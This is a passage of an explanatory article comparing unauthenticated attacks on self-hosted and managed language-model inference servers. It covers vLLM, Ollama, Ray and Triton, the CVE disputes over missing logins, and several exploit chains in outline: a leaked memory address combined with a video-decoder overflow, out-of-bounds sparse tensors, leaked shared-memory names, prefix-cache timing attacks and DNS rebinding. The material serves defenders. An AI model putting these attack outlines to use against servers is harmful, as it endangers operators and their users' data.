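# Attacks on language model servers that need no login and use ordinary requests: self-hosted and managed deployments compared

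## How a request reaches a language model, and who runs the server

A large language model is a large set of numbers called weights. A program called an inference engine loads the weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), accepts requests over a network, computes answers and sends them back. Well-known open-source engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. A student can run one on a single GPU, and cloud companies run the same software across many machines and charge for the answers.

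Some security flaws in inference engines can be exploited without a stolen password or an earlier break-in. The attacker sends an ordinary request, meaning one that goes through a documented interface and uses features available to normal clients. If the request also succeeds without a valid credential, the attack is unauthenticated. The damage can range from a stalled server to remote code execution, in which the server runs the attacker's program. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched vLLM and SGLang for flaws that can be exploited through ordinary requests. They define the attacker as a client that writes its own requests, sets any parameters the interface exposes, and decides when to send and cancel requests. This attacker needs no malformed input and no access to the source code, the weights or the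 host machine. It cannot pick a particular victim or see the server's private state.

Published software flaws usually carry a CVE number, which identifies them in a public register, and often a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Under the current versions of the scale, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical". A CVE number can also refer to a design choice rather than a programming mistake. For example, CVE-2025-63389 refers to the fact that Ollama ships without a login (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*).

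### One request, from link to answer

Suppose someone types "What's in this image?" into a chat program and attaches a link to a photo. The program sends both to a vLLM server. According to its *Architecture Overview*, vLLM divides the work among separate processes. An API server receives requests and returns responses, an engine core schedules the computation, and one worker per GPU runs the model. A typical machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. Other engines do the same jobs but differ in the details.

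The sender's data passes through eight steps before the model sees any of it.

1. The API server accepts the connection and reads the request's headers.
2. If the operator has set a key, the API server checks that the headers contain it. The check is optional, as two engineers at the cloud company Ubicloud make clear: Yucesoy and Li (2025), in *Life of an inference request (vLLM V1)*, describe authentication by key "if configured". Without a key, the request goes straight on.
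3. A parser turns the body of the request, which arrives as structured text, into a list of messages and settings.
4. The API server finds the link and downloads the photo itself. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* gives a default time limit of five seconds for an image, and vLLM's *Security* a default size limit of 256 MB.
5. An image library unpacks the file into pixels. A small file can unpack into an enormous picture, so vLLM by default rejects anything above about 179 million pixels.
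6. The chat template, a formatting recipe that normally comes with the model, merges the messages into one string. It adds markers for where the user's turn starts and ends and where the picture belongs.
7. The tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In a worked example in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, this same question becomes ten numbers. One of the ten stands for the picture. The engine swaps it for a run of placeholders, 41 in the example, which makes the prompt 50 tokens long.
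8. The API server passes the tokens to the engine core, which puts the request in a queue. If the sender has asked for an answer in a fixed format, a third-party library first compiles that format into rules, according to Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, a walk through the code as it stood in August 2025.

The GPU workers run the model only after these steps. They fill the placeholders with a numerical description of the photo, process the whole prompt and produce the first token of the answer. The time from sending the request to producing this token is called the time to first token. The workers then produce the remaining tokens one by one, and the API server turns the tokens back into text for the client.

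Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not change those eight steps. Conventional software carries them out, processing bytes that a stranger has chosen. People outside the engine's project wrote much of that software, including image decoders, parsers and format compilers.

In step 4, the server acts as a client. It opens a connection from its own place in the network to an address that the sender picked. If the address belongs to something the sender could not reach directly, such as an internal database, the result is server-side request forgery. The vLLM developers advise operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch media, especially when it runs in a container with free access to an internal network. Operators have to turn that restriction on themselves. Dynamo, NVIDIA's framework for serving models, refuses links to private addresses unless the operator permits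 them.

### What requests share inside the engine

A GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory to compute a single token. Doing that for one request at a time would waste most of the hardware, so engines use batching, which computes the next piece of several answers together. In an example from Yucesoy and Li, three requests arrive with prompts of 3, 5 and 12 tokens, and the engine can process 10 tokens per round. In the first round it processes all of the first two prompts and 2 tokens of the third. In the second round it generates one new token for each of the first two requests and processes 8 of the third prompt's remaining 10 tokens. It processes the last 2 in the third round. New requests can join at any round.

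Gordic explains that the GPU processes a batch as one long sequence, with all the requests laid end to end. Position numbers and attention masks determine which earlier tokens each token may draw on, and so keep one sender's text from influencing another's answer. This separation depends on the software tracking requests correctly, because the hardware does not isolate requests in the same batch from each other.

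Requests also share memory. For each token it processes, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values. It needs them again for every later token, so the engine stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. When vLLM starts, it sets aside memory for this cache and divides it into blocks, each holding 16 tokens by default, and all requests draw their blocks from the same pool.

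The sharing can go further. Many prompts begin alike, for instance with the same long set of instructions from a chatbot's owner. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the stored blocks when a new prompt starts with the same tokens as an earlier one. vLLM does this by default, and it recognises a match by giving every full block a fingerprint, or hash:

h(i) = H( h(i−1), the tokens in block i, extras )

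Each hash contains the hash before it, so a match on the third block guarantees (barring a collision) that the first two match as well. The extras matter for the photo question. All placeholders look alike, and without something more, two different pictures would produce the same hashes. vLLM therefore adds a hash of the image. The 50 tokens in the example fill three blocks, with two tokens left over. Only full blocks go into the cache, so a second client who asked the same question about the same photo would reuse three blocks and wait less for the first token. (That difference in waiting time is also what timing attacks on caches exploit.)

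When a request finishes, its blocks return to the pool with their contents intact, and later prompts can still match them until the engine needs the space. Ordinary process memory retains text too. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a fresh random identifier in each prompt they sent to model software on their own computers, then searched the process's memory after the answer came back. They recovered prompts in plain text, and wiping memory reduced the residue without removing all of it. The experiment shows that the data in a serving process includes past requests as well as current ones. It does not show that a remote client could fetch the text, because it assumed an attacker who already runs a program under the same user account.

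### What "unauthenticated" can mean

Security reports use the word "unauthenticated" for quite different conditions. In the simplest case, the server requires no credential. Ollama tells users that its local interface, on port 11434, does not require authentication. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach that interface, so the missing login becomes a danger when an operator opens the port to a wider network. A user can also sign in to Ollama's hosted service from the same installation. The software then authenticates requests to the hosted models on the user's behalf, including those that come in through the local interface. A stranger who could reach the port of a signed-in machine could presumably use the hosted models through the owner's account.

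A server may also require a credential but have a way around the check. This can happen because of a bug or because the check covers less than the operator thinks. For example, the vLLM developers warn that their key protects only some of the server's routes. In either case, the operator believes that strangers are locked out.

Open sign-up differs from unauthenticated access because the server requires a valid credential, although almost anyone can obtain one with an e-mail address or a payment card. Such accounts are therefore a weak barrier against a determined sender. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The aim was to collect training data, not to break into a server, so the case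 is little evidence about software flaws, but it shows how easily credentials can be obtained in bulk. Accounts still let the provider limit each sender's rate of requests, link accounts that behave in the same way, and close them. The operator of a server with no login can identify senders only by their network addresses.

CVSS scores do not show this distinction. One component of the score records the privileges an attacker must have before the attack, and "none" raises severity the most. The definition in CERT/CC's *Privileges Required* does not consider how an attacker got an account, such as through a free trial. Accounts that people create for themselves generally do not count as a requirement, provided the attacker can gain the privileges as part of the attack. A flaw rated "none" may therefore still require an account, and the only way to find out is to read the advisory.

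### Inference, model management and internal ports

Everything in the photo example was an inference request, in which a client sends a prompt and the server returns an answer. The server exists to handle these requests, so they are ordinary input.

Engines also have commands for managing models. Ollama's include pulling models from a remote registry, pushing models to it, and creating, copying or deleting models on the server. Administrators need these commands, but customers of a chat service do not. vLLM's nearest equivalent is loading adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, while the server is running. This works only if the operator has switched on two separate settings, and the vLLM developers advise against enabling it on servers open to untrusted clients.

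Finally, some ports carry traffic between machines, either because a model is too large for one machine or because one machine passes its KV cache to another. The vLLM project describes all such traffic as insecure by default. The underlying PyTorch library sends it unencrypted and accepts connections without checks because its developers built it for private networks. One of these services listens on every network interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. An attacker who finds such a port open can attack it without logging in, but not with an ordinary request, because the port isn't meant for clients.

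This distinction is less clear for Ollama, which offers inference and model management on the same port, with no login for either. People who run Ollama on their own computers are both administrators and clients, and they routinely pull new models. A pull command therefore meets the definition of an ordinary request, because Ollama documents it and normal clients send it. If the port is exposed to the internet, anyone who can reach it can use the same commands as the owner. For this reason, Elzer and colleagues treat model management and model use as separate routes of attack, although both use the same port. The separation matters when comparing kinds of server, because a flaw in the pull command is relevant to exposed Ollama installations but reveals relatively little about a commercial service that never offers customers the command. Deployment also matters, since Ollama's own hosted service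 has the same programming interface as the local one but requires an API key for direct access.

### The same request in four deployments

The photo question can now go to four servers that all run the same engine.

The first server belongs to a small firm, which has rented a machine with a public address and started vLLM on it without a key. This is a single-operator server, one that a person or organisation runs for its own users. Anyone on the internet who finds the port can send the question and have the server fetch the link. The data in the process belongs to the firm and consists of its staff's prompts and images, plus any secrets the operator supplied at start-up, which may include tokens for downloading models or keys for cloud storage. A successful attacker gets all of this, but the loss is limited to one organisation.

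Now the firm moves the server to its internal network and puts a customer-service chatbot in front of it. Strangers can no longer reach the engine directly, but the chatbot forwards text from every website visitor. Requiring a key on the engine does not change this, because the chatbot presents the key for everybody. The risk depends on how much the chatbot passes on. If it accepts only typed text, visitors cannot trigger the download in step 4 or the decoding in step 5. If it forwards links without checking them, the server will fetch them from inside the firm's network, which may be worse than before. The server still has one operator, but it can easily have thousands of users whose data should stay separate. Its process contains all their conversations, together with any company documents that the chatbot adds to its prompts, and the engine receives every request from the same client.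 vLLM can keep the visitors' cached prefixes apart if each request carries a secret value, a salt, that goes into the hash of the first block, but the chatbot's developers have to supply a salt for each visitor.

In a managed service, a provider runs the engines and customers send requests to them. Each customer is a tenant, whose data and work the provider should keep separate from other tenants'. If the firm pays for dedicated machines, the provider checks a credential before a question reaches the engine. Only holders of the firm's keys and users of its applications can send requests to that engine. An outsider can't reach it by opening their own account, because the provider sends that account's requests to other machines. The engine process contains one tenant's data, much as in the chatbot case. All tenants may still share the provider's front end, which checks credentials and chooses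 a machine.

Providers usually keep such a service cheap by sharing machines among customers, because a full batch costs little more to compute than a half-empty one. Ubicloud's service appears to work this way. Yucesoy and Li describe customers sending prompts to a common endpoint, which spreads the traffic over a number of vLLM instances. Any customer can send the photo question, and with open sign-up nearly anyone willing to register can become a customer. Prompts from several tenants pass through the same API server and the same batches, and draw on the same pool of KV blocks. The firm's first server was nearly the reverse, since it required no credential but exposed only one organisation's data. The vLLM developers consider salts unnecessary with a single tenant, but with several they recommend a secret salt on every request, which is not the default. Tenants also can't choose whose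 requests share their batches. Where one vLLM installation runs several copies of the engine, Gordic reports that each new request goes to the copy with the lowest load, counted as four times the number of requests waiting plus the number running, and shares a batch with whichever requests are there at that moment.

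## Four views of where the danger lies

The four deployments in the photo example run the same engine but differ in who can reach it and whose data it holds. People who build, attack and sell these systems disagree about where the danger lies. Some blame operators for exposing software that belongs on a private network, while others blame developers for shipping software that is unsafe to expose. They also disagree about where to run a model. Some hold that a managed service protects its customers better than most of them could protect themselves. Others reply that customers who share machines endanger one another.

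### The case against the operator

An inference engine can be one part of a larger system, like the database behind a shop's website. Shoppers reach the database through the shop's application, which checks who they are and passes on only what it needs to. If an engine sits behind an application in the same way, its developers can leave logins, encryption and rate limits to other software that already handles them well.

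The vLLM developers rely on this assumption. They tell operators to block all incoming connections except those to the API server's port, and to put that port behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests first and forwards only the kinds the operator has approved. Inside this perimeter, an optional second interface, meant for other programs on the same private network, has no login or encryption. The engine also loads files from its cache directories without checking whether anyone has altered them, although some of the formats can contain program code. According to the same guide, PyTorch's developers intend the features that connect vLLM's processes only for internal communication, and left out authorization to improve performance. Similarly, according to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, Intel's model server neither restricts access nor encrypts traffic, and operators should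 place it behind a proxy or load balancer that does both.

The argument is strongest for Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs across a cluster of machines. The inference engine vLLM can use Ray to run a model across several machines. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, and it does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of hidden malware. No patch could remove that danger without also removing Ray's basic function. Ray's developers therefore write in its security documentation that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Under their guidance, whoever provides the machines must supply a controlled network, and whoever writes the programs must decide which ones need separate clusters, because Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster.

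vLLM inherits this trust model. When it runs across several machines with Ray, it copies nearly all of the API server's environment variables to the workers by default, and these can include keys for cloud storage. The vLLM developers defend the choice by pointing out that anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can already run code on every machine in it. Withholding a few variables would not create a real boundary.

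Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, said in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had not added a built-in login because one might even do harm. It feared that users would trust the login too much and leave their clusters otherwise badly protected.

### The case against the software

Critics accept that a firewall or proxy would stop most strangers, but object that developers know many users will not set one up. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a report from a service that scans the internet for open systems, describes the typical user as someone who follows the quick-start guide, changes one setting to reach the model from another computer, and moves on. LeakIX considers this normal behaviour and holds the maintainers responsible for providing secure defaults.

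LeakIX argues that a login limits who can reach bugs, not that it prevents them. If an engine has no login, attackers need no credentials to reach any flaw found in it later, whether the flaw is in a file parser or in the code that runs the model. Adding a login looks easy by comparison, since it takes one setting for a key and about 20 lines of code to check it.

One precedent is Redis, a data store that once accepted connections from any network without a login. After attackers had compromised thousands of installations, its developers added a protected mode in 2016 that refuses outside connections unless the operator configures them. MongoDB, a database, had similar defaults, which its developers changed after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017 and demanded ransom. LeakIX describes a similar history for the search engine Elasticsearch, and reports that all three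 projects had first defended themselves by saying that the software was meant for trusted networks.

Redis and MongoDB are imperfect comparisons for Ollama because they accepted connections from any network as soon as someone installed them, whereas Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine. An exposed Ollama server usually means that somebody changed a setting. LeakIX responds that Ollama gives no warning when someone makes that change.

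The critics' other argument is that even a correctly configured firewall doesn't keep out strangers' input, because applications such as the small firm's chatbot pass it to the server. If a visitor uploads a hostile picture, the image decoder still has to handle it. The vLLM developers seem to accept this in practice, whatever their guide assumes about networks. They have added several limits that would matter much less if only trusted programs could send requests. Besides limiting images, vLLM caps the length and size of audio it will unpack. It also checks embeddings (ready-made numerical descriptions that a client can send in place of text or media) before expanding them, because a payload of a few hundred bytes can declare a size of hundreds of gigabytes. Finally, it caps the number of alternative answers a single request may ask for. The default is 16,384, and the developers suggest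 64 or 128 for public servers.

Attackers can also reach internal servers through a web browser. A flaw registered as CVE-2025-62593 let them attack a developer who ran Ray on a laptop and opened a malicious page, or saw a malicious advertisement, in Firefox or Safari. The attack used DNS rebinding, which points a website's name at an internal address so that the browser treats an internal service as part of the site. The page could then submit a job to Ray from inside the network, and Ray would run it. According to OSV's *Ray is vulnerable to Critical RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, the same method could reach Ray servers elsewhere on a company's private network. Ray had a check meant to refuse requests from browsers, but a page could get around it. Version 2.52.0 fixed the problem.

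The attack requires the victim to visit a malicious page, so it is less convenient than scanning for open ports. Still, it shows that a private network is not enough protection, because it can reach a developer who runs Ray on a laptop behind a home router and has not exposed it to the internet. The advisory blames Ray's long-standing decision to have no login.

### Is a missing login a flaw?

The dispute over blame also appears in the CVE register, where researchers have filed missing logins as flaws. The first case was Ray, about which researchers published five reports in November 2023. Anyscale soon fixed the bugs described in four of them. The fifth report, CVE-2023-48022, was that anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can run code through it.

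Anyscale replied on November 30, two days after the record appeared. It argued that anyone who can send requests to Ray's control panel can already run any program, because Ray offers that as a service, so an attack that ends in running a program gives them no new power. It placed the security boundary outside the cluster and said the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale used the same reasoning to call the other four reports bugs rather than vulnerabilities. But it granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login as an extra layer.

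NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is still labelled "Disputed" and includes the vendor's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray isn't intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The entry classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery, which doesn't match its description of attackers running code through the job interface.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), two researchers at the security company Oligo, argue the other side in *ShadowRay 2.0*. They agree that the behaviour is a design feature and safe on a trusted network, but object that users often ignore the warning and that attackers have exploited this in more than one campaign. Since Anyscale never treated the missing login as a bug to patch, a security scanner can detect the problem but cannot list a version that fixes it.

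Anyscale kept its promise two years later. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a login based on a shared secret token and conceded that the old arrangement had been "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Saglam described the feature as "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but in Ray 2.52.0 it stays off until the operator turns it on. VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE numbers, registered that default as a new flaw on November 26, 2025, and withdrew the entry six days later at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE register. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and conflicted with the 2023 record.

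These reasons are hard to reconcile. If the vendor's model decides what counts as a flaw, the 2023 record should have been withdrawn too, since it contradicts the same model. The register keeps one entry for the missing login and has withdrawn another for a login that exists but is switched off, even though the two conditions have the same consequence for an operator.

The Ollama record is newer and appears less controversial. MITRE published CVE-2025-63389 on December 18, 2025, describing an "authentication bypass" in versions up to and including 0.12.3 that lets remote attackers manage models without permission. The term "authentication bypass" can mislead because Ollama's local interface has no authentication to bypass. The category in the full record, "missing authentication for critical function", fits better. The version limit can also mislead because it suggests that a later release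 closed the gap, although Ollama still tells users that the local interface requires no login. An operator who upgrades past 0.12.3 may clear a scanner's warning without making the port any less exposed.

The severity is also debatable. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) includes a score of 9.8 from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which rated the possible damage to secrecy, integrity and availability as high. A day after publication, CISA had recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and would gain total control if it succeeded. Liu, who reported the flaw, is more guarded about the worst outcome in *CVE-2025-63389 Public Disclosure* (2026). Liu says attackers could discover installed models, manage them without authorization and manipulate their behaviour. Liu mentions code execution only as a potential result of a malicious model configuration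 or of prompt injection, meaning text that subverts a model's instructions, so CISA's score seems to assume the worst case.

Ollama's maintainers explained their position well before the record existed. Users began asking for a key in October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor supplied working code for a login, and Ollama's founder turned it down, suggesting "doing this with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". The founder later explained that people use many different login systems, so Ollama concentrates on an interface that works behind any proxy. LeakIX collected these remarks from the project's public discussions. They amount to the same defence Anyscale gave for Ray, yet NVD's *CVE-2025-63389 Detail* (2025) has no "Disputed" label.

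A CVE number or a "Disputed" label is a poor guide to how dangerous an open port is. An open Ray cluster lets anyone who reaches it run any program immediately, because running programs is the service Ray provides. Someone who reaches an open Ollama server can use, copy or delete models, but needs a further flaw to run a program of their own. The missing login is therefore more serious in Ray, where the register records a dispute, so if anything one would expect the labels to be reversed.

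Both sides can be right about the same incident, because an attack on an exposed server needs both an open network path and software that accepts commands from anyone who reaches it. Closing the path or requiring a working login would have stopped the attack. Anyscale now recommends both, and Ray's documentation presents the token as an addition to a controlled network, not a substitute for one. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether login should be on by default. That would take everybody a little effort, including people who run a model on one laptop that is never connected to anything. Leaving it off avoids that effort, but anyone who then makes a mistake bears the whole loss.

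### The case for a managed service

If so much depends on operators getting the details right, having fewer operators may be better. A provider can require a credential from every customer, patch all its machines at once and employ people to watch the traffic. A small firm with one GPU server may do none of these. If it runs Ollama, it may not even notice an attack, because Ollama, according to LeakIX, does not log requests by default.

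Ray allows a direct comparison because Anyscale develops the open-source software and also sells a hosted version. When Anyscale responded to the five reports in November 2023, it had already fixed the bugs on its own servers, while people who ran Ray themselves had to install updates. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the missing login never affected hosted customers because their clusters have authentication enabled. Self-hosted users did not get a built-in login until November 2025, and they still have to turn it on. Anyscale has an obvious interest in giving this account, but Lumelsky and Elbaz, who criticise the open-source default, also state that the attacks they found in 2025 did not involve Anyscale's hosted products. Ollama similarly requires authentication for its hosted interface but not for its local one.

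The comparison concerns a missing login, the easiest flaw for a provider to fix, so it reveals little about flaws that a paying customer could trigger after logging in.

A provider takes on only part of the security work. Under what cloud companies usually call shared responsibility, the provider secures the machines and software it runs, and customers secure their accounts, their settings and whatever they build on top. For example, keys for Ollama's hosted service never expire, so a leaked key works until its owner revokes it, and Ollama tells customers to keep keys out of browser code and source control. Even a provider that patches every engine on the day a fix appears may process requests from someone who found a customer's key in a public code repository.

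### The case against sharing

A managed service also gives access to people whom a single operator would keep off the machine. Wiz, a cloud-security company, points out that "AI models in practice are actually code". Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions which run as soon as a server loads the file. On some platforms, customers can upload their own models as an ordinary request. The provider then runs strangers' programs on machines shared among customers, so each customer's security depends on how well the provider isolates those programs from one another.

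Wiz tested the idea on Hugging Face, a large platform for hosting models. Its researchers uploaded a model that ran their code on the shared service, and Wiz concluded that an attacker in the same position could have reached other customers' models. Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickle files and flagged those it considered dangerous, but ran them anyway because much of its community still used the format. Wiz worked with Hugging Face to fix the weaknesses, and expects other providers that run customers' models to face the same problem.

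This argument covers only part of the market. Many managed services offer a fixed list of models that the provider chose, and customers send only prompts, media and settings. For these services, the worry is the memory that requests share.

Prefix caching is the best-known example. An attacker guesses how somebody else's prompt begins, sends the same words and measures the time to first token. A quick answer suggests that the engine had already stored that beginning. The vLLM project tracks this as CVE-2025-46570 and cites research in which the timing separated cached from uncached beginnings with an AUC of 0.99. Given one prompt of each kind, an attacker could use the delay to identify the cached one about 99 times in 100. The research reached that figure with only eight tokens in common, half of vLLM's default block, so the test presumably used a system that caches in smaller pieces.

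vLLM can also mix up tenants' pictures, with no need for timing at all. A client may attach its own identifier to an image, so that the engine can recognise the image later without hashing it again. If two clients use the same identifier for different images, the engine keeps whichever arrived first and uses it for both. The later client gets an answer about someone else's picture. The vLLM developers make clients responsible for choosing identifiers that nobody can guess. The default, which derives the identity from the image itself, does not have this problem.

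Both mechanisms are a risk when people who don't trust each other share an engine. A firm whose staff all trust each other has little to fear when only they use the engine, but the risk still applies to its public chatbot. Dedicated machines remove the risk between tenants.

### How a managed service can be both safer and riskier

Providers can be better at security than most of their customers while sharing still adds dangers of its own. A little arithmetic shows how. Take one firm and one year, and let

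- p be the chance that attackers break into the firm's own server,
- q be the chance that attackers break into the provider's platform,
- f be the fraction of customers whom such a break-in affects, and
- r be the chance that another tenant harms the firm through the shared engine without breaking into the platform.

When these chances are small, the managed service is the safer choice for the firm if

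q × f + r < p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5%, q is 2%, f is one half and r is 1%. The firm's risk is then 5% on its own server and 2% with the provider, so the firm should move. Among 1,000 such firms, separate servers would lead to about 50 break-ins a year, while with the provider an average of about 20 firms would be affected. Half of that average comes from rare years in which a single break-in hits 500 firms at once. The sharing risk, r, did not exist before the move.

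Suppose the firm is careful and keeps its engine on a private network, so p is only 1%. If nothing else changes, the managed service is twice as risky as the firm's own server. People who warn about sharing tend to have a careful firm like this in mind, while those who recommend managed services tend to think of a careless one.

The formula gives all harms equal weight, even though an attacker who controls the server has gained much more than a tenant who learns that a certain prompt is in the cache. But it shows that neither side can settle the question by argument alone, because the answer depends on measured quantities.

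### The questions that divide them

Six questions of fact underlie most of the disagreement.

1. What can an ordinary request do? If the worst outcome is wasted computing time, an open port is mainly an expense. If a picture or a prompt can make the server run a program, a firewall does not protect an engine behind a public chatbot, and the developers have to fix the parsers. If only management commands are dangerous, a proxy that blocks them would be enough.

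2. Does requiring a key help? LeakIX expects a simple key to keep out casual attackers. Anyscale worried about false confidence, and the vLLM developers warn against relying on their key alone. The answer depends on how many flaws an attacker can reach before the check, or through routes that the check does not cover.

3. How often do attackers go after these servers? A scan that finds thousands of open ports measures opportunity. To estimate p, one also needs to know how soon attackers find a new server, and whether they steal data and take over machines or merely help themselves to free answers.

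4. What can tenants do to each other? A timing signal that works in a laboratory may disappear in the noise of a busy service, and a provider may use salts or separate machines. Tenants might also slow down or corrupt each other's answers, which calls for different defences from those that keep prompts secret.

5. How far does a breach spread? On a single-operator server it can reach one organisation's data and whatever else its network connects to. On a shared platform it may stop at one container or extend to every customer.

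6. Who repairs flaws faster? A provider can update all its machines in a day, but customers can't easily check that it has. Operators of open-source engines can read the advisory and install the fix themselves, and some of them never will.

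## Whether an ordinary request can take over a server or read its memory

The worst thing an ordinary request can do is run the attacker's program on the server. Until version 0.14.1, vLLM had a flaw that let a client run commands on the machine by sending a link to a video. Flaws in other engines have let clients copy parts of a server's memory or make the server connect to addresses inside its owner's network. Several flaws with equally high severity scores, however, do not involve an ordinary request.

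### A video that takes over a vLLM server

CVE-2026-22778 combines two flaws in how vLLM handled images and videos. Both affect the steps that fetch and unpack media before it reaches the model.

The first flaw leaks a memory address. To hijack a running program, an attacker usually has to know where its code and data are in memory. Operating systems make this hard through address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which puts them in different places each time the program starts. When a client sent vLLM a broken image, the image library PIL raised an error that included a memory address, and vLLM sent the error text back to the client. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leak reduced the number of possibilities an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about 8. A wrong guess normally crashes the process, so without the leak an attacker would crash the server repeatedly with almost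 no hope of success.

The second flaw is in a video decoder. According to the vLLM project's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) quotes at length, vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library. OpenCV uses a bundled copy of FFmpeg, a separate program for handling media, to decode the frames. If the frames are in the JPEG 2000 format, a hostile file can make the decoder write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the surplus overwrites the memory after it. An attacker who controls the surplus can replace an address that the program will later follow, and so choose what it runs. The attack needs the leak because the new address has to be valid.

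vLLM relies on PIL, OpenCV and FFmpeg, which are third-party libraries. Its own code accepted a link from an unauthenticated user, passed the linked file to OpenCV and returned the raw error text. Someone who audited only vLLM's own code might have found nothing worse than an overly detailed error message.

The request that reaches the decoder is well formed and contains a link to a video, which the interface accepts. Only the file behind the link is malicious, so a proxy that inspects requests would detect nothing suspicious.

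GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a shortened copy of the advisory, lists versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 as affected and gives a severity score of 9.8. The score is for an attacker with no credentials, because vLLM requires no login unless the operator sets a key. According to the advisory, even a key would not have stopped the attack, because one route processed requests before checking the key.

The attack requires a model that accepts video, because a server running a text model never calls the decoder. A server that accepts pictures but not video presumably returned the same revealing errors, but lacked the overflow that the attack also needs. The day after publication, MITRE's record listed no exploitation but rated the attack as automatable.

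The leak was harder to close than the advisory suggested. The developers' fix strips memory addresses from error messages at four places in the code. Six days later, they added routes that build their own error messages and bypass all four. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) lists versions up to 0.23.0 as still affected. This second entry has a severity score of only 5.3, because an address alone does not let an attacker run a program. But a leaked address would save an attacker most of the work if another overflow were found in any library vLLM uses to decode images, audio or video.

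### Embeddings that overwrite memory

Besides media files, strangers can send embeddings to vLLM in place of text. CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how vLLM unpacked them.

An embedding arrives as a tensor, an array of numbers. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to load it, has a compact "sparse" format for arrays that are mostly zeros. An array of a million numbers with only three nonzero values is stored as three entries, each with a value and a position. To use the array, the software expands it by writing each value at its stated position. If a position lies outside the array, the software writes the value into memory that belongs to something else.

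PyTorch can check for this when it loads the array. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), a change in PyTorch 2.8.0 left these checks off by default, and vLLM did not sufficiently validate clients' arrays itself.

NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists the flaw in versions 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. It says the flaw could crash the server and "potentially" allow remote code execution. This is weaker evidence of a server takeover than there is for the video flaw, whose advisory traces the attack from the request to a command on the server.

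The embedding attack's score is also lower, at 8.8 in OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). The two ratings differ only in the privileges the attacker needs, which are "none" for the video attack and "low", meaning an ordinary user account, for the embedding attack. Yet a default vLLM server has no accounts, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the same interface as unauthenticated.

Each description is correct for some servers. In the photo example, anyone on the internet could have sent the embedding to the small firm's open server, while a managed service would have required a customer's key. Wiz researchers quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* cover both cases by saying that any user with access to the interface could exploit the flaw.

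### A private memory region in NVIDIA Triton

Wiz also found a possible route to code execution in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source server for running many kinds of models. It uses a documented feature to access something the feature was never meant to access, and does not depend on a decoder or an unusual file format.

Triton runs models written in Python in a separate process. The main server exchanges data with that process through a shared memory region with a unique name that outsiders should not know. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a remote client could learn the name by sending a certain kind of request that triggered an error message containing it.

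Triton also lets clients name a region of shared memory where the server should read inputs and write answers, which avoids copying large amounts of data over a network. Triton did not check whether that region belonged to the client or was one of the server's internal ones. An attacker with the leaked name could therefore read and change the private data that the two processes exchanged, using only inference requests and other documented calls.

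From there, according to Wiz, an attacker could run a program by corrupting the data structures in the region or forging messages between the processes. Wiz did not publish the details, and says only that the chain could "potentially" give a stranger full control. NVIDIA is similarly cautious about CVE-2025-23319, one of the three flaws in the chain, saying that a request could cause a write outside the intended memory, which might lead to code execution. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reprints NVIDIA's description in *CVE-2025-23319* (2025). The flaw has a score of 8.1 and affects versions before 25.07.

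A separate finding from the hacking contest Pwn2Own makes the worst case more believable. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes another overflow in how Triton handles messages between its processes. An attacker without a credential could combine it with other flaws to run programs as root, the account with full control of the machine.

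The attacks on vLLM and Triton both began with an error message that revealed information the server's defences depended on. Either leak would look minor by itself, so an operator who patches only flaws with severity scores of 9 or above could leave the first step of such an attack unpatched.

### A model file that carries memory out of Ollama

An attacker can steal data from a server without running a program on it. CVE-2026-7482, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama, let a client copy part of an Ollama server's memory.

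Ollama clients can upload a model file and ask the server to quantize it, which means converting its numbers to a different precision, usually to make the model smaller. The file states the size of each array of numbers it contains, but Ollama did not check those sizes against the amount of data in the file. If a file declared more data than it held, the conversion read past the end of the data and saved the neighbouring memory in the converted file as part of the model.

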